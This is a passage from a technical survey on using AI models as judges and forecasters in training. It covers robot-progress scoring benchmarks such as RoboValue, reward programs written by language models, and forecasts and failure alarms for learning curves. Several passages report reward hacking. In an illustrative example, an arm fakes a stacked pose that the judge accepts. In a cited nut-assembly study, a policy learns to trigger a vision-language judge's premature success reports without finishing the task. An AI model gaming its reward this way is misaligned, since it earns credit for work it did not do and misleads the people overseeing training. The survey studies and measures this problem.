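TOPReward looks very good by this measure when it uses the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B. Across 33 collections of robot recordings, Chen and colleagues report a VOC of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL on the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better, at 0.57 against 0.43 for TOPReward. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chat format that Google's interface imposes may be part of the reason, since chat formatting also lowered TOPReward's scores on open models.

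However, a judge that ignores the picture and reports the elapsed time also gets a VOC of 1. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that VOC also penalises a judge for correctly noticing a setback. Suppose the true progress at five moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, because the robot drops something just before the third. A judge that reports these values exactly gets a VOC of only 0.7, while one that reports the elapsed time still gets 1.

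Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, therefore use a second test, Cycle-VOC. They play a successful recording forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second, so

Cycle-VOC = (VOC of the forward half − VOC of the backward half) / 2.

A perfect judge has a VOC of 1 in the forward half and −1 in the backward half, so it scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The clock has a VOC of 1 in both halves, because its score keeps rising while the robot undoes its work, so it scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Liu and colleagues ran such a clock through their benchmark and got exactly these values.

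TOPReward with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B had a VOC of 0.94 in their tests but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25, because its scores often kept rising as the task was being undone. The method does respond to content, since the average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04 when Chen and colleagues paired videos with instructions for other tasks. The model seems to identify which task the robot is working on, and then to score success higher the more of that work the video contains.

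A similar confusion can enter through training data. Many specialised progress models learn from labels that rise steadily with time, although a robot may spend half an episode retrying one grasp. For *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) divided progress among the steps of a task and, within each step, according to how much the picture changed. On test data from the same collections as its training data, their model had a VOC of 0.81, against 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On RoboValue's unfamiliar tasks, ProcVLM scored 0.51 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol 0.99. (RoboValue used ProcVLM's written answers and not its separate numerical output, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

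### RoboValue

RoboValue covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world, including stacking blocks, making toast and laying out a tea set. The test set contains 2,792 recordings of robots controlled remotely by people. In some, the robot makes no mistakes, while in others it makes a mistake and then leaves it, corrects it, or tries and fails to correct it. Other recordings contain several moments that look alike, or show the same task done in a different order. Liu and colleagues also repeated many of the tests with another type of robot and in changed surroundings.

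At each moment, a model sees only the video so far, or a sample of it. In the zero-shot track, it gets no demonstration of the task. The benchmark groups its measures into four dimensions:

- Task-state understanding: whether a successful attempt ends with a higher score than a failed one, and whether the score rises less when the video stays the same but the instruction asks for something else.
- Temporal progress: VOC on ordinary recordings and on recordings with repeated views, and the backward half of the Cycle-VOC test.
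- Failure and recovery: whether the largest drop in score coincides with the start of the mistake, and whether the score moves in the right direction during the mistake, the correction and its outcome.
- Value consistency: whether the score moves steadily during flawless work, and whether a step earns the same credit when the robot does it earlier or later.

On each dimension, random scoring gets about 0 and a perfect judge would get 100 or close to it. Negative values are worse than random. The clock gets 0 on temporal progress because the backward half counts for as much as the other two measures together. The first and third dimensions each make up 30 per cent of the overall score, and the other two make up 20 per cent each.

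| Model | Trained for the job | Task state | Temporal progress | Failure and recovery | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | yes | 71.85 | 81.44 | 15.60 | 52.12 | 52.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | 51.34 | 89.97 | 12.77 | 55.48 | 48.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no | 57.80 | 69.15 | 4.75 | 46.74 | 41.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 58.50 | 66.86 | −2.17 | 38.39 | 37.95 |
| RoboMeter-4B | yes | 40.39 | 52.90 | 5.27 | 42.75 | 32.83 |
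| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | no | 42.92 | 54.28 | 0.30 | 34.08 | 30.64 |
| RynnValue-4B | yes | 58.37 | 43.36 | −13.33 | 37.28 | 29.64 |
| RynnValue-8B | yes | 51.75 | 42.59 | −9.89 | 32.75 | 27.63 |
| TOPReward-32B | no | 25.32 | 34.46 | −10.83 | 43.78 | 20.00 |
| TOPReward-8B | no | 26.75 | 22.80 | −6.45 | 35.51 | 17.75 |
| ProcVLM-2B | yes | 6.89 | 29.52 | −3.98 | 28.09 | 12.40 |
| RoboFAC-7B | yes | 1.66 | 14.99 | 0.72 | 26.24 | 8.96 |
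| LIV | yes | −4.50 | 5.73 | 4.49 | 22.87 | 5.72 |
| RoboReward-8B | yes | −9.46 | 42.83 | −13.20 | 0.00 | 1.77 |
| RoboReward-4B | yes | −11.67 | 42.88 | −11.24 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| VLAC-8B | yes | 4.45 | 18.03 | −26.99 | −2.16 | −3.59 |
| VLAC-2B | yes | −9.41 | 8.74 | −26.25 | −2.93 | −9.54 |

"Trained for the job" means that developers trained the model to assess how well someone, usually a robot, is carrying out a task. Flora, for example, is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ratings of outcomes, single actions and task steps. Only the six rows marked "no" are experimenter models without fine-tuning. (The zeros for RoboReward's consistency are not measurements. Liu and colleagues excluded it because it gives only five different scores.)

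Three of the general-purpose models beat every specialised model except Flora. Flora is only slightly ahead overall, and most of its lead comes from understanding the task better. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora each scored the successful one higher in 90 per cent of pairs, compared with 89 per cent for Gemini and 88 per cent for Claude.

All of them did worse when a single detail of the instruction changed. Liu and colleagues wrote four false versions of each instruction, with a different object, action, position or condition, and checked whether the true one produced the largest rise in score. Flora passed this test in 70 per cent of recordings, Claude in 53, Gemini in 50 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 47. Changes to the object caused the most trouble; for example, GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the true instruction 61 per cent of the time when only the object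 differed, compared with 94 per cent when the action differed.

GPT-6.1 Sol's strength is following progress. Its Cycle-VOC was 0.96, so it detected when the robot was undoing its work. On recordings with repeated views, its VOC was 0.90, against 0.56 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Liu and colleagues link this to their prompt, which tells the model to keep crediting completed steps unless they are undone. But Gemini and Claude received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference.

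### Mistakes and recoveries

The score is 89.97 for progress but 12.77 for failure and recovery, even though a mistake is a loss of progress. One reason for the gap is that a recording played backwards shows the whole task being undone over a long stretch, while a slipped grasp is brief and may look much like a successful one.

The largest drop in GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for an episode was, on average, 30 per cent of the episode's length away from the start of the mistake. The average was 32 per cent for random scores and 25 per cent for Flora. In a two-minute episode, 30 per cent is 36 seconds, which is too far off for the experimenter to tell which movement went wrong.

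The other half of this dimension checks the direction of the score at each stage. The score must fall during the mistake. If the robot doesn't try to correct the mistake, the score must not recover. If the robot does try, the score must rise during the attempt, then rise further if the correction works or fall if it doesn't. A recording passes only if the score moves correctly at every stage. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the recordings with uncorrected mistakes, which have two stages, and 12.5 per cent of the others, which have three.

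| Percentage of recordings passed | Mistake left alone | Successful correction | Failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23.4 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.6 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.8 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Flora | 17.1 | 36.2 | 26.2 |

None of these four models did better than chance on mistakes that the robot left uncorrected. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose after 89 per cent of successful corrections but fell after only 48 per cent of failed ones. If these scores were used as rewards, a learner could get credit for fumbling with a dropped object without picking it up.

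A judge fails the test if it keeps its score low throughout a failed correction, because the score has to rise during the attempt. Many experimenters would be satisfied with such a judge. This strictness doesn't affect the figures for mistakes with no attempted correction.

Liu and colleagues did not test D&A, so it is unknown whether describing the scene first would help. Training on failures has helped only partly. RoboFAC, a model trained to explain robot failures, judged the direction of the score slightly better than any other model in the zero-shot track but ranked near the bottom overall.

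Wang and colleagues show how well a model can estimate progress when it is trained on the specific task. Their data set, ReSTEP, has 3,156 episodes of one robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Wang and colleagues used these marks to build a target curve that falls during each mistake and then climbs again. Their model, REMORA, uses a memory of earlier frames and is biased toward estimates close to its previous one. On the bottle task, its estimates differed from the target by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 for SARM, an earlier trained model. SARM was slightly better at putting moments in order of progress, but REMORA's curve was much smoother.

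These errors are small, but the test is easier than RoboValue. Both models trained on the same two tasks, and only 25 of the 120 bottle test episodes contained a mistake. Every episode in the data set ended in success, so the data can't show whether either model would recognise a correction that fails. Wang and colleagues did not test any released general-purpose model.

### Why a few false alarms are too many

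When real successes are rare, a judge that is usually right can still give most of its rewards to failed attempts. Suppose 2 per cent of 1,000 episodes from early training succeed, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly passes 5 per cent of the failures. It would then reward 18 successes and 49 failures.

| | Episodes | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 18 |
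| Failures | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 rewarded episodes, or about 27 per cent, are real successes. In general, the share is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the success rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

Recognising every success would raise the share of genuine rewards only to 29 per cent. To make 90 per cent of the rewards genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 0.2 per cent. The problem shrinks as the learner improves, and at a success rate of 50 per cent, about 95 per cent of the original judge's rewards would be genuine. The rewards are therefore least reliable at the start, when the learner most needs guidance.

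Requiring two positive verdicts would help a great deal if the errors were independent. About 16 successes and two or three failures would pass, so 87 per cent of the rewards would go to real successes. But if the same model judges the same video twice, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes. A second camera angle or a different model would be a better check.

Published accuracy figures rarely show how many failures would pass a fixed threshold. If a model ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly, for example, that number is still unknown. Chen and colleagues tested success detection on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, and a version of TOPReward ranked a success above a failure 96.5 per cent of the time. That is a strong result, but successes and failures were almost equally common, so even a fairly high false-alarm rate would do little damage.

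### What learners do with the errors

The example so far assumes a fixed false-alarm rate, but the rate can rise during training because the learner moves towards whatever earns rewards. Suppose an ordinary attempt at stacking succeeds 2 per cent of the time. With the judge above, its expected reward is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. Suppose the arm can also hold the red block just in front of the blue one, so that it looks stacked from the camera's position, and that the judge accepts this 30 per cent of the time. This trick has an expected reward of 0.30, over four times as much, so training will favour it although it never succeeds. Once the arm uses only the trick, the false-alarm rate will have risen from 5 to 30 per cent, even though the judge is the same.

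Random errors can also harm learning. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped some of the verdicts in a correct reward signal. Learning got sharply worse as more failures were counted as successes, but missed successes did much less damage. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) came to the same conclusion for rewards from vision-language models. In its experiments, learning failed completely when the simulated reward model rewarded later steps before the earlier ones were done.

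*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a clear case of exploitation. A policy was trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, and the policy learned to produce the situations that triggered these premature reports.

Using video-based scores as the reward can also work very well. Memmel and colleagues trained a real robot arm to put fruit in a bowl. The starting policy succeeded 10 per cent of the time because it kept picking up a toy-like ice cream cone, included as a distraction. With D&A's scores as the only reward, the policy reached 100 per cent in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward's scores, it ended at 5 per cent because TOPReward gave high rewards for both the cone and the banana.

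This result comes from one task, in which the mistake is easy to put into words. A description written without knowing the instruction will include "ice cream cone" if that is what the robot picked up. The comparison is also uneven, since D&A used Gemini 3 Flash and TOPReward used an open model with 8 billion parameters. Still, the result shows that a released model can supply a usable reward on a real robot when the error to be corrected is plainly visible.

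Using the scores to select from existing recordings is less risky. Chen and colleagues collected 50 human demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a robot arm to imitate them, giving more weight to moments when TOPReward's score rose. The arm did better on all six tasks than it did with plain imitation. It placed a doll in a box in 10 of 10 trials instead of 7, and its score for putting a cube in a cup rose from 6 to 9 out of 10. With only ten trials per task, differences like these could easily be due to chance.

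A wrong score does limited harm here, because the learner only imitates what people did and so can't search for the judge's weaknesses, and because no moment can count for more than twice the normal weight. But the learner also can't discover anything that the demonstrations don't contain.

### Reward functions written as code

In OMNI-EPIC and CurricuLLM, a language model writes the reward as a program that reads the simulator's state, so neither system needs to judge attempts from video. *Eureka* (2023) was an early system that used a language model this way. The rewards in *Game On* also read the simulator's state, but they were written by hand.

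Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) extend the idea in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. In their system, LIMEN, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes one program that calculates the reward and another that selects and transforms the information the learner receives. Software trains a policy with each pair of programs and measures how often the policy succeeds. The next prompt contains an earlier pair to improve, the best pairs so far, and recent failures with their error messages. A search tries 30 pairs, costs 3 to 11 dollars in language-model use, and takes one to seven hours on a graphics processor.

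They tested this on three grid-world tasks and two simulated robots. The best pairs led to success rates of 99 per cent for picking up an object, 99 for placing one object next to another, and 85 for a sequence of steps across several rooms. A robot arm following a moving point reached 45 per cent, and a four-legged robot that had to withstand pushes reached 48.

Jaswal and colleagues also ran the search with the learner's observations fixed, so that the model could change only the reward, as in Eureka. The placing task reached only 19 per cent and the multi-room task 1 per cent. The standard observations in these tasks don't include the objects' relative positions, and a better reward does not make up for that. On the robot arm, changing only the reward worked better than changing both (70 per cent against 45), because the raw measurements already contained what the learner needed.

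Writing good programs took trial and error. When the model wrote 30 pairs without feedback from training, their average success rate was 2.1 per cent on the placing task and 0.8 per cent on the multi-room task. Even the best of the 30 fell far short of what the search found.

Selecting the best result from the search also inflated the success rates. The best pair for the robot arm had a success rate of 67 per cent during the search, based on three training runs. When Jaswal and colleagues used it to train ten new policies for the same number of steps, the average was 45 per cent. The four-legged robot's rate fell from 55 to 48 per cent. Jaswal and colleagues report the lower figures as their main results.

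Code and video judges need different things from the experiment.

| | Reward written as code | Score from video |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Exact state of the simulator | Camera images |
| Other requirements | A separate measure of success and many training runs | An instruction and a model call for each score or episode |
| Typical failure | The code rewards the wrong thing, or the learner lacks the information it needs | The model misreads the scene or assumes success |
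| Use on a real robot | Only with sensors that supply the same state | Direct |

Like OMNI-EPIC, LIMEN measures success separately from the reward, so the search drops a reward program if policies exploit its flaws without doing the task. But in LIMEN a person has to supply the success measure, and Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that the search would be much harder without a reliable one. On a real robot, a vision-language model could judge success from video, but its false positives would then affect which reward programs the search keeps.

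## Reading learning curves and deciding when to stop

Verdicts on single episodes, whether they come from code or from video, add up to a learning curve. Someone has to read that curve while the run trains, and the reading involves four questions that people often treat as one:

1. Has the run converged?
2. Where will the measured quantity stand at the end of the planned budget?
3. Will the run fail, for example because the reward collapses or the loss jumps and never recovers?
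4. Should the experimenter stop it?

Whether to stop also depends on what else the compute could be used for, so it can be right to stop a run that is still improving. Zhang and colleagues' design uses a single yes-or-no answer to decide both whether a skill has converged and whether to stop training it.

Whether a run has converged, what its final loss will be, and whether something is wrong with it are separate questions. During warm-up, for example, the curve can be flat only because the learning rate is still low. The run has not converged, its final loss is still unknown, and nothing is wrong with it. A reader can tell it from a stalled run only by checking the configuration.

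An early plateau is harder to judge, because even the run's configuration may not show whether to stop. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a language-model agent whose entropy fell to 0.04 during training, which would usually suggest that the policy had stopped exploring. Right afterwards, its success rate jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. Stopping the run when entropy fell would have left the agent with about half the success rate it later reached.

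### Extrapolating a curve

Researchers forecast learning curves with fitted formulas long before language models could read them. For reinforcement learning on language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far, and R(C) is the share of held-out questions that the learner answers correctly. R(C) starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the compute at which the learner has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. The remaining improvement is A − R(C), so a good estimate of A would show whether the run has converged.

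The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat at both ends, so a flat stretch could come from a run that has barely begun or one that has finished. Khatri and colleagues exclude roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours from their fits because including them made the results unstable.

They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run using a recipe they had chosen for its stability, and the next 50,000 closely followed the predicted curve. They measured progress on 1,000 held-out questions with 16 answers to each, which gives a much smoother curve than the training rewards that most experimenters watch.

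*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the upper plateau usually appears only late, beyond the budget of most runs. Earlier data are therefore a weak guide to the ceiling, and a simpler formula in which the reward rises with the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as one with a ceiling. Forecasts from both formulas were reliable up to twice the observed compute in mathematics but varied more on coding and planning tasks.

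Forecasts matter most when learning curves cross. For example, two invented recipes might both start at 0.2, with B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.5 and a C_mid of 1,000 hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.6 and a C_mid of 4,000 hours. After 2,000 hours, the fast recipe leads by 0.40 to 0.33. The curves cross at 8,000 hours, and after 100,000 hours the slow recipe leads by 0.58 to 0.50. Khatri and colleagues found real methods that looked better with little compute but ended up worse with a lot.

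Successive halving, a common way to save compute, trains many runs briefly, stops the worse half, and repeats. It assumes that learning curves mostly do not cross. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) calls this assumption a crude heuristic and proposes an alternative, LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves. LC-PFN takes the start of a real curve and estimates how likely different continuations are. Searches that used these estimates to decide when to stop runs were two to six times as fast as searches that used the comparison methods.

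*The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes a more careful rule based on probabilities. The rule discards a run only if its probability of ending up worse than the best result so far exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a run with a 10 per cent chance of beating the best result continues.

How often curves cross also depends on the experimental setup. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) compared language-model training runs with different batch sizes. The loss halfway through training was a poor guide to the final order when a timescale in the optimiser's settings varied with the batch size. Holding that timescale fixed kept the curves in order, and the best batch size was clear after about a quarter of the training.

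### The TEA LEAVES benchmark

Curve-fitting methods use only the numbers, whereas an experimenter also knows the settings, the code and the purpose of the run. Zhao and colleagues built the TEA LEAVES benchmark to test how much a language model can do with all this information. It contains 682 public training runs: 150 of pretraining, 150 of fine-tuning, 150 of reinforcement learning, and 232 community runs that 184 authors uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Every run trains a language model, so the benchmark doesn't include robot policies.

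A forecaster receives the learning curve for the first 20 per cent of the planned budget, along with the configuration, a description, and excerpts from the training code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30 to 100 per cent of the budget, with a middle estimate and an 80 per cent interval for each.

One question concerned a tiny one-layer language model trained for 1,058 steps. Its loss fell from about 11.2 to 6.8 in the part of the curve shown. Claude Opus 5 noted that having one layer limits how low the loss can go, and expected a small extra drop as the learning rate declined towards the end. It forecast a final loss of 4.98, and the actual value was 5.14. Claude's average error over the eight points it forecast was 0.045, compared with 0.58 when it saw only the curve.

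Losses and rewards come in different units, so Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest one, which repeats the last observed value. For each run they calculate

ratio = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value,

and the skill score is

S = 1 − geometric mean of the ratios.

If a forecast is off by 0.07 on average and repeating the last value is off by 0.20, the ratio is 0.35 and the skill is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and a forecast with a larger error than that scores below 0. Skill over several runs uses the geometric mean of their ratios, so halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out. If the same forecaster had a ratio of 1.5 on a second run, its skill over both would be 1 − √(0.35 × 1.5), or about 0.28.

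### Smooth losses, noisy rewards and sparse logs

The table shows the skill of the 11 language models and 8 other forecasters. The column for losses combines pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Forecaster | Kind | Losses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | language model | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | language model | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | language model | 0.63 | 0.26 |
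| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | language model | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | language model | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | language model | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | language model | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | language model | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | language model | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | language model | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| LC-PFN | curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 |
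| Power law | curve fitter | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Average of three formulas | curve fitter | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| FT-PFN | curve fitter | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| NCPL | trained on past runs | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| NeuNeu-NoLoss | trained on past runs | 0.28 | not run |
| Chronos-2 | general time-series model | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | general time-series model | −0.46 | −0.39 |

On smooth losses, the best language models predict about as accurately as LC-PFN, and the small differences between them could be due to chance, but they do well on different runs. On the quarter of runs that LC-PFN predicted best, GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were 1.35 times as large as LC-PFN's, and Claude Opus 5's were 1.71 times as large. On the rest, both models had clearly smaller errors than LC-PFN. An experimenter would gain from using each where it is stronger, but can't know in advance which runs those are.

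On rewards, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, has a clear lead over LC-PFN. Its skill was 0.33 with the curve alone and 0.43 when it also had the configuration, description and code, so that information accounts for about a third of the lead. GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing from the same information. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on losses but poorly on rewards. In half of its answers, the predicted curve went outside the range of rewards that the run ever reached. It kept forecasting further improvement, and an experimenter model with this bias would rarely stop a run.

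The extra information helped most with the warm-up problem. On pretraining runs where the learning rate was still rising for at least half of the part shown, it reduced Claude Opus 5's error by 36 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 28 per cent. On other pretraining runs, it increased Claude Opus 5's error by about a third.

Background knowledge can also make a model's forecasts worse. Some of the fine-tuning runs went through the same data several times, and when the prompt mentioned this, Claude Opus 5 expected the learner to memorise the data. It typically predicted a fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the actual one. In one such run, the loss fell from 0.625 at the cutoff to 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 forecast a final loss of 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information.

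The skill score leaves out 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs, and these matter for judging convergence. Their logged quantity stayed constant after the cutoff, so repeating the last value has no error and the score's ratio is undefined. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a perfectly constant curve for 16 of them and Claude Opus 5 for 10. This suggests that the models may be able to recognise a run with nothing left to gain, but the sample is small, and a constant log may also mean that the run was broken from the start.

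Community runs were much harder. Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.31, GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.30 and LC-PFN to 0.07. The logs of community runs are sparse, with about 7 measurements per 2 per cent of the run, compared with 59 in the curated sets of losses. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the curated curves and added comparable noise, even the best smooth curve fitted with full knowledge of the outcome became almost as inaccurate as on the community runs. On the 92 community runs that used reinforcement learning, three of the language models they examined were no more accurate on average than a forecast that repeats the last value.

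The models may have seen some of these public logs in training. To check, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs that began after they finalized the test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.74 on these, against 0.64 for LC-PFN, so memorization cannot explain their results. Only 19 of the new runs used reinforcement learning, and most of the others were pretraining runs with smooth loss curves. The tests also did not cover newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which RoboValue included.

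### Past runs help more than extra effort

A researcher who has watched similar runs has some idea of how a new one will continue. Zhao and colleagues imitated this experience with a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of 125 questions about losses, software compared configurations to find the three most similar runs and added their complete curves to the prompt. It excluded runs from the same sweep as the run in question, where a sweep is a group of runs that differ only in a few settings.

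Retrieving three learning curves from runs similar to the new one reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39 per cent and Claude Opus 5's by 42 per cent. The similarity was essential, as GPT-5.6 Sol got no clear benefit from three random runs or from the closest matches in a database of only 17 runs. But retrieval more than doubled the error on 11 to 16 per cent of the questions.

Much of the benefit comes from the curves, whichever model reads them. The curve fitter FT-PFN, given the same three runs and their settings as numbers, scored 0.82 on skill, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. FT-PFN did better on fine-tuning and GPT-5.6 Sol on pretraining. A laboratory with good records could therefore use either, though a language model can also work with descriptions that nobody has converted into numbers.

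The database test had no questions about rewards, so it is unclear how much past runs would help with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models on thousands of logged runs. These models matched the best language models at predicting losses, but on the benchmark's reinforcement-learning runs they did worse than repeating the last value.

Giving the models more time and tools helped little. In another test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could open files, run Python and take up to twenty turns, and in one version they could also search papers and code. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.09 to 0.11 in skill on fine-tuning runs but showed no clear gain elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. An agent cost 2 to 5 times as much as a single answer, or 4 to 18 times as much with search. In a smaller pilot, the agents fitted curves in most attempts, but none changed a forecast after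 writing it down.

### Warning of a failure

Forecasting a healthy run is different from noticing that a run is about to fail. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that failed through a jump in KL divergence, a collapse in reward, a lasting jump in loss, or non-finite values. They matched each with two healthy runs and had every monitor estimate the probability of failure.

They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

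| Monitor | 2% of the budget before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The language models are better than chance, but no better than decision trees trained on other failed runs. LC-PFN, which was among the best at forecasting losses, is useless here. It was trained on artificial curves that level off smoothly, unlike the curves of failing runs.

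A second test used alarms, because an experimenter cannot decide when to act from a ranking alone. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The decision trees caught 41 per cent of the failures, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 per cent for a simple rule based on the size of the training updates, and 29 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

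The exception was a threshold on KL divergence, which caught 51 per cent. Zhao and colleagues had used a KL criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures, so this result is partly circular. The threshold can still be useful for detecting that kind of failure, but not as a general warning system.

Stopping runs automatically on these alarms would have lost more of the runs' budget than it saved. The decision trees' alarms came early enough to save an average of 20 per cent of the budget per failing run, but their false alarms took away an average of 17 per cent per healthy run. Across the 100 failing and 200 healthy runs in the test, this amounts to 20 full budgets saved and 34 lost. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the totals are about 7 saved and 30 lost. This comparison somewhat understates the savings, because it counts them only up to the moment of failure, and a broken run that nobody notices keeps using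 compute. But fewer than one run in three probably fails in practice, which would make the losses from false alarms larger relative to the savings. Using an alarm only to prompt someone to look at the run avoids most of this loss.

Experimenters also watch entropy, but it has no single danger level. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) counts a run as collapsed if its reward falls below half its current value within 50 steps and stays there for at least 10. In its experiments, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of problems in reinforcement learning, describes the opposite pattern in its most typical failure, where entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05. The catalogue also lists runs that look stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapse. A forecaster in TEA LEAVES would see only those 80 steps of a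 400-step run.

Combining entropy with other signals helps to detect collapse. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, low entropy alone would have caused three false alarms, including one for the run that improved at an entropy of 0.04. The experiments rewarded agents for their predictions as well as for the task, and this extra reward caused several collapses. The paper's alarm required three conditions at once: steadily falling entropy, predictions that could hardly improve any further, and answers stuck at one length. In runs not used to set its thresholds, it detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the alarm would miss a collapse, and the second condition applies only to agents that make such predictions.

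Earlier warnings may require measurements from inside the learner. In a test with a planted fault, *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) found unusual patterns in the weight updates about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the overall size of the gradients were still falling. A language model that receives only those two curves cannot detect such a fault that early.

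### Choosing which runs to continue

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models could choose between runs. They trained 72 small language models for 500 steps each, in groups that differed in learning rate, schedule and code. In half of the runs, the code froze the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) from step 150. The models being tested saw only the first 100 steps, so the learning curves did not show the change, but a description mentioned it.

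GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss for all 36 pairs that differed in this change. Picking the run currently ahead was right 46 per cent of the time. The models did no better than that when they were given the settings but no description.

The change always made the result worse, so assuming that any described change is harmful would also have scored 36 out of 36. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 runs, in which some changes helped by unfreezing embeddings that had been frozen since early in training. GPT-5.6 Sol again ordered all 36 pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 5 ordered 35 correctly. In 18 further pairs, the run that was behind at the cutoff always finished ahead. Both models picked the run that finished ahead in all 18 pairs when given the descriptions, and in none without them.

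This is strong evidence that the models can predict which way a described change will move the curve before the effect appears. But both sweeps tested the same mechanism, with effects more than ten times as large as the usual variation between repeated runs. Many changes researchers try are smaller and less familiar.

Deciding which runs of a sweep to continue is closer to the experimenter's job. Zhao and colleagues tested this decision by replaying existing sweeps. They simulated training every run to 20 per cent of its budget and continuing only the most promising ones, then compared the best of these with the best run in the whole sweep. Continuing m of n runs uses 0.2 + 0.8 m/n of the full budget, so continuing one run out of 16 uses 25 per cent.

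The table shows how many runs each method had to continue to keep the average shortfall within 1 per cent of the sweep's range of final results. The options tested were one run, a quarter of the runs and half of the runs.

| Sweeps | Keeping the current leaders | Choosing by GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Marin pretraining (6) | a quarter | one |
| DCLM pretraining (4) | half | one |
| Open-R1 fine-tuning (3) | a quarter | half |
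| Marin fine-tuning (10) | one | a quarter |
| Reinforcement learning, main set (6) | one | a quarter |
| Reinforcement learning, additional set (3) | half | half |

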